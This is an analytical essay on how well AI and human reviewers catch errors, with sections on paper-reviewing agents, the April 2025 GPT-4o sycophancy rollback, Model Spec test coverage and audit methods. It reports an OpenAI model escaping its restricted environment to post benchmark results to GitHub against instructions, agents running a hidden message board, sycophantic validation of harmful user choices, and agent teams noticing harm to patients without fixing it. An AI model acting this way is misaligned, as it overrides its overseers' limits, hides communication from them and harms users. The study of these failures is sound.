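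Each figure is based on about 45 errors, so most have a margin of error of 8 to 16 percentage points. Even so, the rates for citations in astrophysics are clearly low. A reviewer can find swapped digits by comparing two parts of the same paper, but a misreported finding looks normal until someone opens the cited paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did so in its astrophysics reviews, according to the logs. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, was required to read them. This gave it an advantage in astrophysics but not in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of the machine learning literature.

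These results also depended heavily on long, detailed instructions. When the researchers gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, with the same model and tools, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors instead of 61%, and 34% of the machine-learning errors instead of 73%. With the short request, it wrote no scripts to check the astrophysics papers, although it could have. An author who receives a fluent report may be unable to tell whether the system checked any numbers.

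In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. They checked 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. To estimate what it missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. It did best on formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

The checker flagged 4.7 mistakes per published paper on average. If both rates applied to all the papers, the average paper would have about 3.9 real mistakes that the checker flagged and 2.6 that it missed. This estimate is rough because the confirmed flags came only from papers with at least one potentially serious mistake, and natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

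Both teams considered only errors with a definite right answer. They did not assess whether a result was new or important, and Zubeldia and colleagues also excluded missing controls and questions of interpretation.

### Concerns that human reviewers raised

Many software projects now give coding agents instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that describe the project's conventions and the commands to run. A wrong line can mislead an agent throughout the project, and compilers and tests do not detect it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to these files and found that 72% received no substantive review of the instructions.

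The researchers then gave three AI reviewers 446 changes, along with the whole project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes that the researchers judged valid. OpenCode raised 75 of these concerns (3.9%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and Codex 25 (1.3%). Together, the three raised 132 of the 1,912 (6.9%).

| What the human reviewer objected to | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
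|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The content has little value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A command or link does not work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The content is out of date | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| It refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

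Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers find errors they can verify but miss those that need judgement. The table supports this only in part. Two of the reviewers raised about 5% of the objections that a rule should not exist, as high a rate as for wrong facts, and almost none of the formatting concerns. All the rates are low, and most differences between rows depend on a handful of cases. The clearest gaps are content of little value and references to things that never existed.

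Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed and 55% of those the AI reviewers raised, so the missed concerns were not trivial. The researchers had used authors' responses as one sign that a concern was valid, which inflates both percentages but doesn't explain why the percentage is higher for the missed concerns.

### Why the two results are so far apart

Several things help explain why AI reviewers found 91% of one kind of planted error but only 4% of the concerns in the instruction files. Researchers must be able to insert a planted error at one place and score it as found or missed, which favours errors a reader can detect by comparing or calculating. In the instruction files, a third of the concerns were about something missing, and many others depended on what the project's members wanted.

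Researchers know every error they have planted, but a list of human concerns includes only problems that people noticed, so an AI reviewer scored against that list gets no credit for finding a real problem that every human missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several were impressed that AI reviewers had opened the authors' code and found errors there. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have looked at the code.

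Effort and scoring also play a part. Yang and colleagues used each product's standard review command, and a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. Longer instructions might have helped, as they did with the scientific papers. The scoring was also strict. An AI reviewer had to raise the same concern as the human, even though two competent reviewers may pick different faults. A useful baseline would be how many of one person's concerns a second person raises independently. Still, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which single AI tools found 20–32% of the known issues in ordinary code, so instruction files do seem unusually hard to review.

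As with the checks on bank transfers, the share of errors an AI reviewer finds depends on the mix of errors as well as on the reviewer. A reviewer that finds 80% of the errors it can verify from the text and 4% of the rest will find 42% of all errors if half are verifiable, but only 19% if a fifth are.

In the instruction-file reviews that Yang and colleagues collected, 19% of AI comments were about formatting, compared with 3% of human comments, while 5% of AI comments were about missing content, compared with 25% of human comments. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported incompleteness as the most frequent problem with AI comments, and 54% said it occurred at least half the time.

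Adding another AI system to check the reviews is of limited help. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined whether review comments by people and AI described the paper under review correctly. They found factual errors in 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers. Given one wrong comment and one correct one, GPT-5.5 rated the wrong one as less likely to be true 63–68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

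### When the error is something missing

The legal paper *From Process to Evidence* gives a missing precedent as its example of an error that leaves no trace in a draft. New York's courts have a model rule, which judges may adopt, that requires people who use AI for filings to review the text carefully and ensure it contains no fabricated cases or other fabricated material. Yet the paper reports that a New York judge called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem with AI-generated filings.

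The paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such omissions even in principle. That is slightly too strong, since a lawyer who knows the area may remember the missing case. But that knowledge comes from outside the draft, and people who represent themselves in court usually lack it, though they face the same duty.

Omissions are also common in AI-written code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported software problems. Official tests showed that 101 attempts were defective, and 76 of those left out something the fix needed. In one case, the code was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The model added a sensible-looking check, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the code still accepted 1.

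When small AI reviewers saw only the changed code, they missed most omissions. One accepted all nine omissions in a set of 32 attempts. The researchers then gave the reviewers an organised but unverified list of requirements and possible gaps. With this list, GPT-4.1 rejected 10 of 11 defective attempts (91%) but also 18 of 21 acceptable ones (86%), so its rejections were almost useless for telling defective attempts from acceptable ones.

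The reviewers could use good evidence about what was missing, but that evidence was hard to produce. Given results from the official tests on 122 other attempts, five of six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good fixes than they had with the unverified list, and two made no mistakes. In practice, though, nobody would need the reviewer's verdict if those tests were available. With tests that another AI system wrote, the reviewing process caught 76% of defects and still rejected 66% of good fixes.

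### Human code reviewers who start from an AI review

When an AI review misses errors, whether they are found depends largely on whether people look beyond the review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs. They compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers did a third of these without an automated review, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared the complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

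| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Problems reported (average) | Problems the developer added (average) | Different lines commented on | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated review | 50% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 484 | 42 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 4.7 | 371 | 56 |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 5.6 | 407 | 57 |

The number of problems developers added themselves is the total they reported minus the supplied comments they kept. When developers started from ChatGPT's review, they reported more problems but added fewer of their own. Some reduction was inevitable because ChatGPT had already listed problems they would have found. But two developers rated ChatGPT's additional points as less serious, on average, than the planted problems.

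ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' finished reviews contained 50%. If developers kept all the planted problems ChatGPT had found, they found about 14% of those it had missed. If they kept 89%, the average share of ChatGPT's comments that they kept, they found about 22% of those it had missed. Developers with no automated review found half of all the planted problems.

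These estimates probably exaggerate the loss of attention. They combine averages with a median, and ChatGPT may have listed the easy problems, leaving those that developers would often have missed anyway. The experiment was also small. The estimated odds of finding a planted problem were almost exactly the same with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from half to twice the odds without the review. The study used GPT-4, and newer models would list more.

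With ChatGPT's review, the 24 developers commented on fewer different lines, and their comments were concentrated where ChatGPT had already commented. Two people who start from the same AI review are more likely to miss the same things, so a second reviewer adds less protection. Tufano and colleagues recommended showing the automated review only after the developer has inspected the code. Reviewers took longer with either kind of automated review, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they were no more confident in the result.

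Prompts can also direct reviewers' attention usefully. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which comments already on the code helped 85 participants find particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred reviews that started with the AI's comments, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show how many problems they missed that the AI hadn't mentioned.

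### People judging AI output with AI help

Researchers have also studied people who use one AI system to judge the output of another. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to separating errors that an AI reviewer reports from those it leaves out. Researchers planted mistakes in the output of a three-agent AI judge of teaching videos, and experts checked that output. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where the judge reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. They also objected to 10% of the correct output.

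Catching a mistake didn't always change the final rating. When the AI was wrong, the experts revised 21% of their own ratings, hardly more than the 17% they revised when it was right. Counting only their objections would overestimate how much their oversight improved the final ratings.

In most other experiments, the AI answers every question, so they test the effect of wrong advice more than the effect of no advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing its output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions it got right. On the 76 it got wrong, people did 5.3 points better than without help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall gain of about 10 points. People adopted the AI's wrong answers more than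 half the time, but they would have got many of those questions wrong without it.

An AI assistant's effect on people's accuracy depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI fact-checker to help them judge whether statements were true. Seeing its verdict made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no overall gain. When they saw only the evidence it had collected and had to reach their own conclusion, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on statements the AI judged correctly and was no worse on those it misjudged.

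*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a more favourable example. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, and the reviewer must check that the case meets a set of legal requirements. People working with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. The assistant addressed the requirements one by one, which leaves less room for people to mistake silence for approval than a review that comments only on faults.

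### An AI reviewer that expects few errors

AI systems can also check less when they have reason to expect fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review financial briefs, each with nine figures from companies' quarterly reports. The model could look up one line of a report at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 600 minutes. A full check of nine lookups therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

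Of 40 drafts, 12 contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, 30%, the AI reviewer caught all 12 errors. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Nine of the 12 errors then reached the client.

This was reasonable given the reviewer's instructions. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. The reviewer reasoned like Moray's operator who rarely looks at a reliable instrument, but from a false premise. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it hadn't become worse at recognising errors.

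Adding a warning that the stated record was unverified made little difference, and seven of the 12 errors still passed review. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but looked nothing up.

Lijo also derives how long a reviewer should search when an error becomes gradually more likely to turn up. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, κ the average number of minutes needed to find one, c the cost of missing it and R the cost of repairing it. The best search time is

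κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

Searching for errors isn't worthwhile when the error rate q is below q₀. When q is above q₀, a reviewer who knows q lets errors through in a share q₀ of drafts, whatever q is. In this range, better drafts save searching time but don't make the finished work more accurate. If the reviewer assumes an error rate m times too low but still does some checking, m times as many errors get through.

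The result applies directly to partial checks. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, and an automatic check covers half of these errors and catches 90% of the ones it covers. After the check, 5.5% of drafts still contain an error, but a reviewer who thinks the check covers everything expects only 1%. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10 minutes, this reviewer searches for less than a minute, although the best time is about nine minutes. Errors then remain in 4.7% of finished drafts, compared with 0.85% if the reviewer had searched for the best time.

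The formula assumes that reviewers adjust their effort gradually, which the Claude model did not do. In tests with error rates between 2% and 30%, it checked either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of its reviews. The experiment used one model, planted errors and costs written into the instructions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other reviewers.

### Teams of agents and problems outside anyone's task

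Dividing work among several AI agents creates another reason to check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to favour one goal over the other.

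In the teams, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 1 and 5 points with the remaining two.

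The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than a single agent.

Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for whether anyone had attempted a fix. By this estimate, the three behaviours account for 84% of the difference. Less testing by teams accounts for only about a quarter of the difference, and fewer attempted fixes account for more than half. Teams were often aware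 of a problem and did not act on it. These shares depend partly on the order of the adjustments, and some unmeasured feature of a run could have affected both the agents' behaviour and the result.

Having agents review one another's parts didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole program. A group chat had mixed results. The most reliable remedy combined a document of safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Without the lead, each coder could complete an assigned part correctly while the assembled program missed patients, and no agent was specifically responsible for fixing that.

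The evidence was weaker on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation. The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the first task, had the smallest on this one. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The combined remedy was still the most reliable, but for one model it closed only part of the gap. All the models were versions of Claude, so Srinivasan and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with other companies' models.

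## A release decision without the relevant test: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automatic tests and with trial users, but some of the company's expert testers had doubts. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them against their interest.

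OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

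OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one in which ChatGPT praised someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. Some users were probably testing how far the model would go. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

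### The change in the rewards

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

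A small example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 2 points and raises its score on user ratings by 3. If the main signal has a weight of w and user ratings have the rest, flattery changes the total score by

−2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 5w

At w = 0.8, flattery lowers the score by one point, so training discourages it. Two changes each reduce w by 0.15. With either change alone, w is 0.65 and flattery still lowers the score by a quarter of a point. With both, w is 0.5 and flattery raises the score by half a point, so training encourages it, even though neither signal has changed. A developer who tested each change alone would have seen no reversal.

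### What the reviews showed

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it examined | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some felt that it was slightly off |
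| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the better candidates |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

The safety result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company made many versions of the update, chose a handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores, and tried those on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

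The user tests were therefore weak evidence that the update was better for people. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well. Choosing the most popular of several versions added a second round of selection. If popularity and frankness had a correlation of −0.3 among five versions, the formula from the discussion of training implies that picking the most popular would lower frankness by about 0.35 standard deviations on average.

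OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because some testers felt that something was wrong. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI gave the numbers too much weight, because none of them could have revealed the problem. Suppose one update in ten makes a model seriously sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those updates and 20% of the others. Their unease raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 25%. Good offline scores leave it at 25% if sycophancy doesn't affect them. If trial users like 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others, a good user test raises it to 33%. On these assumptions, the user test result that persuaded OpenAI to launch was a reason to investigate further.

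The argument depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about nearly every update, a manager can learn little from those doubts, and OpenAI's decision looks more reasonable than it does in hindsight.

### A missing test, a misjudgement or a bad reward?

The missing test is the best-documented explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy, which left the error uncovered. The company had already identified it as an error in its Model Spec (its written rules for model behaviour). The version dated 11 April, two weeks before the release, included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). A test was also feasible. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

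But a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. OpenAI did evaluate hallucination and deception, but it used the results mainly to track progress, not to block launches, and it could have treated a sycophancy score the same way. The previous version also had a similar fault, which a test that looked only for deterioration since that version would have missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although chief executive Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

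The case for a misjudgement rests partly on what the testers said, and the sources differ on this. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the team did name the problem before the launch, OpenAI overrode a specific warning, not just a vague feeling. In a blog post, Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B test results override the testers' concerns.

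The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause of the flattery, but the public evidence for it is limited. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account gave only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. OpenAI did not report training the same update without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the flattery came from the model's instructions rather than its training.

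These explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. The rewards probably made the model more sycophantic, the evaluation results didn't show this because no test measured it, and OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts. Only the decision to release could have gone differently without any new measurement or training.

### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence came from proxy measures or qualitative judgement and the A/B tests looked good. The second promise concerns the launch decision itself, so it could help with problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

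The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the release and what scores an update needed to pass.

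### How developers measure sycophancy

The April 2025 Model Spec suggests two kinds of test. On factual questions, the substance of the answer should not depend on the user's phrasing, so a tester can ask the same question twice, worded to favor a different answer each time, and compare the responses. Matters of opinion have no fixed answer to compare. For these, the Spec calls for constructive criticism, like that of "a firm sounding board", so someone has to judge whether the praise was deserved.

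Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applied the second kind of test to real conversations. From a random sample of 1 million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model judged whether the assistant had been willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly.

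It found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones, and the average rate for all other topics was about 7%. A release test would hide this difference if it reported only the average, or if it drew most of its prompts from careers and health, which together made up more than half of the conversations.

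Anthropic's explanation for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations is only partly convincing. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback adds 9 percentage points wherever it occurs, six more pushbacks per 100 conversations would raise the rate by only about half a point, and the gap is about 18 points. Either pushback has a much larger effect in conversations about relationships, or something else matters more. Anthropic also mentions that Claude usually gets only one side of the story, which seems a better explanation.

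Anthropic used these findings to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. It then tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, with each new model continuing the conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The test is deliberately hard, so its rates don't show how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

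Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. A Claude model also graded the answers during training, and automated graders scored the conversations in the study. If the graders overlook the same faults, training could teach a model to exploit that, and the test would still show an improvement. OpenAI had a cruder version of this problem when it used thumbs-up ratings for both training and testing. The measure could also miss the opposite fault, because a model that contradicted people needlessly might score well on willingness to push back.

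### Counting tests clause by clause

Sycophancy is one topic among many in OpenAI's Model Spec. In March 2026, the company published tests for the whole document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses. For each prompt, another model scores the answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

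Those 225 clauses are the ones with prompts. Measuring coverage also requires knowing which clauses have none. In a Foretellix blog post (2026), an engineer who has spent decades testing chips and self-driving vehicles looked for such gaps after a different OpenAI incident. An internal model working on a programming benchmark had been instructed to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's materials said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there.

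The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires models to follow the higher authority when instructions conflict, and to lean towards asking before a potentially damaging action if an instruction's source is unclear. But a user who assigns a benchmark normally wants the model to follow the benchmark's instructions too. The Model Spec has a separate clause about users implicitly delegating authority in this way.

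| Part of the Model Spec | Published prompts |
|---|---|
| General clause on following the chain of command | 47 |
| Clause on implicitly delegated authority | 0 |
| Four clauses on controlling and communicating side effects | 0 |
| Two clauses on confirming before an irreversible action | 0 |

OpenAI's public tests covered the general rule heavily but left out the clause that mattered most in this case. About 8% of all prompts test the general clause. A model that broke the other seven clauses every time could still score 100%.

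Even a clause with a few prompts has thin coverage. If we treat the prompts as a random sample of the situations a clause applies to, a model that passes all 47 could still fail in up to about 6% of those situations, and one that passes three out of three could fail in up to about 63%. The average clause in the suite has fewer than three prompts, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution" view.

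Other people can repeat the count, because the instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* explain how to select prompts by clause and Foretellix published its script. Guo and Wolfe don't list the number of prompts for each clause, so their description can't confirm the 47. Their description is consistent with the zeros, because they say that the public prompts cover only text conversations and that OpenAI uses other, internal evaluations to test agents, which take actions as well as answering.

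The main objection to drawing conclusions from the count is that a zero shows only that the public suite has no test, and OpenAI may have a private one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the public suite as one part of a wider programme that includes targeted tests of sycophancy. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had marked the GitHub case for testing but never tested it, though it warns that this relies on public information and could be wrong. The incident could have happened whether OpenAI had no test for this kind of conflict or had one that the model passed. Outsiders could tell which was true only if developers disclosed more, and Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how well their models follow such rules.

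The method is more powerful inside a company, where staff can see all the tests. If OpenAI had made such a list of its deployment evaluations before releasing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the list would have shown no tests for "Don't be sycophantic". *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of several developers' models, avoids such gaps by using a model to write test prompts for every statement in a developer's rules. Neither approach finds behaviour that the rules don't mention. After reports that OpenAI's agents had run a hidden message board for months, Foretellix suggested adding communication between agents to the list of things to test.

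## Measuring and reducing misses where no check exists

A list of missing tests, like Foretellix's count for the Model Spec, shows where errors could get through, but not how many do. An organisation knows how many errors its reviewers found and has to estimate how many they missed. It can recheck a random sample of the work, plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, or compare the findings of two people who worked separately.

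### Random audits

A reference book might have 5,000 statements that no software can test. Reviewers read them all and correct 200 errors. An editor then draws 200 of the 5,000 at random, researches each one from scratch and finds 12 that are still wrong. That is 6%, which suggests that about 300 errors remain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.5% to 10%, or 175 to 500 errors. The reviewers therefore missed about 300 of about 500 errors, so their uncovered miss rate is about 60%, with a range of 47% to 71%.

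Reader complaints can't replace the random draw, because readers report the errors that are easy to notice. The main drawback of the random draw is the work it takes, since halving the width of the range requires four times as many items, and each must be examined thoroughly. Rare errors take even more work to measure. If only one statement in 1,000 were wrong, an audit of 200 would find no errors about four times in five. The editor could then say only that the error rate was probably below 1.5%, which allows for 75 errors in 5,000 statements when there are really five.

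The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random tax audits on a large scale. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they pay people, and the IRS uses these reports to verify tax returns. But it receives no such report for most of what a self-employed plumber earns. The table combines misreporting rates based on audits of returns for 2014–2016 (IRS, 2023) with the latest dollar figures, from *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (IRS, 2024).

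| Outside reporting of the income | Main examples | Share misreported | Tax lost, 2022 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some | Partnership income, capital gains | 15% | $71 billion |
| Little or none | Sole proprietors, farms, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

Income with little or no outside reporting accounts for 47% of the $381 billion that individuals underreported in income tax. The dollar figures assume that people behave as they did in 2014–2016, so they don't measure any change in compliance since then. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the IRS delayed an update due in autumn 2025 and that the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. The 2022 figures were still the latest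 in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

The steep rise from 1% to 55% is not purely an effect of missing checks. A business has more complicated accounts than an employee, so its owner has more chances to make honest mistakes. But honest slips should go in both directions, and these mostly didn't. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, examiners found that 65% of people with sole-proprietor income had underreported it, by an average of about $13,500. Only 7.5% had overreported it, by about $3,500. In total, the understatements came to more than 30 times the overstatements. (This doesn't prove intent, since people are also quicker to notice a mistake that costs them money.)

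Auditors also miss things, so the IRS compares what different examiners find on similar returns, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and adds the difference. This raises the estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion, which implies that examiners detected about half of it. For sole proprietors, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) describes its final estimates as two to four times what examiners found. If the editor of the reference book detected errors at the same rate as these examiners, the 12 errors would become about 23, and the book would contain about 575 errors instead of 300.

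The adjustment is too low if no examiner detects a certain kind of evasion, and too high if the "best" examiners object to correct entries. The IRS can't test it by auditing the same taxpayer twice. The method also needs examiners who have each handled 15 or more returns with the same kind of income. That is becoming harder because the IRS, short of resources, cut its sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000. Other things being equal, the smaller sample makes the margin of error more than three times as wide. GAO recommended that the IRS investigate why its examiners miss so much. By July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new method, according to GAO.

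### Planted errors

Planting errors lets reviewers' misses be measured without a perfect auditor, because whoever planted the errors knows where they are. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, they miss 40%. If they also find 90 real errors, and the real ones are just as hard to find, those 90 are about 60% of the total, so there are about 150 real errors and 60 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 105.

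The method's main weakness is that it assumes planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, when the studies of AI reviewers suggested that they tend to be easier. Someone also has to think of an error before planting it, so the method gives no estimate for errors that nobody has imagined. It can still test whether reviewers catch omissions. For example, a law firm could delete the controlling precedent from a finished brief and see whether its reviewers notice.

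Airports routinely plant errors using software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm learns that the threat was artificial, and one who clears the bag gets a message about the miss.

The planted threats may also make screeners more likely to find real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The researchers attributed the misses to reluctance to say "yes", not to reduced ability to see the target. Planting threats therefore also increases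 false alarms, which at an airport means more bags to open by hand.

These are laboratory results, and real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure how many more its screeners would find. Planting threats also changes the miss rate being measured, because screeners then see threats regularly. An employer who planted errors for a week and then stopped would probably underestimate the miss rate for the rest of the year.

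Someone must also keep a record of every planted error and remove the ones that reviewers missed, since any left in place become real errors. Consent matters too. In 2021, a maintainer of the Linux operating system banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code without permission to see whether reviewers would accept it.

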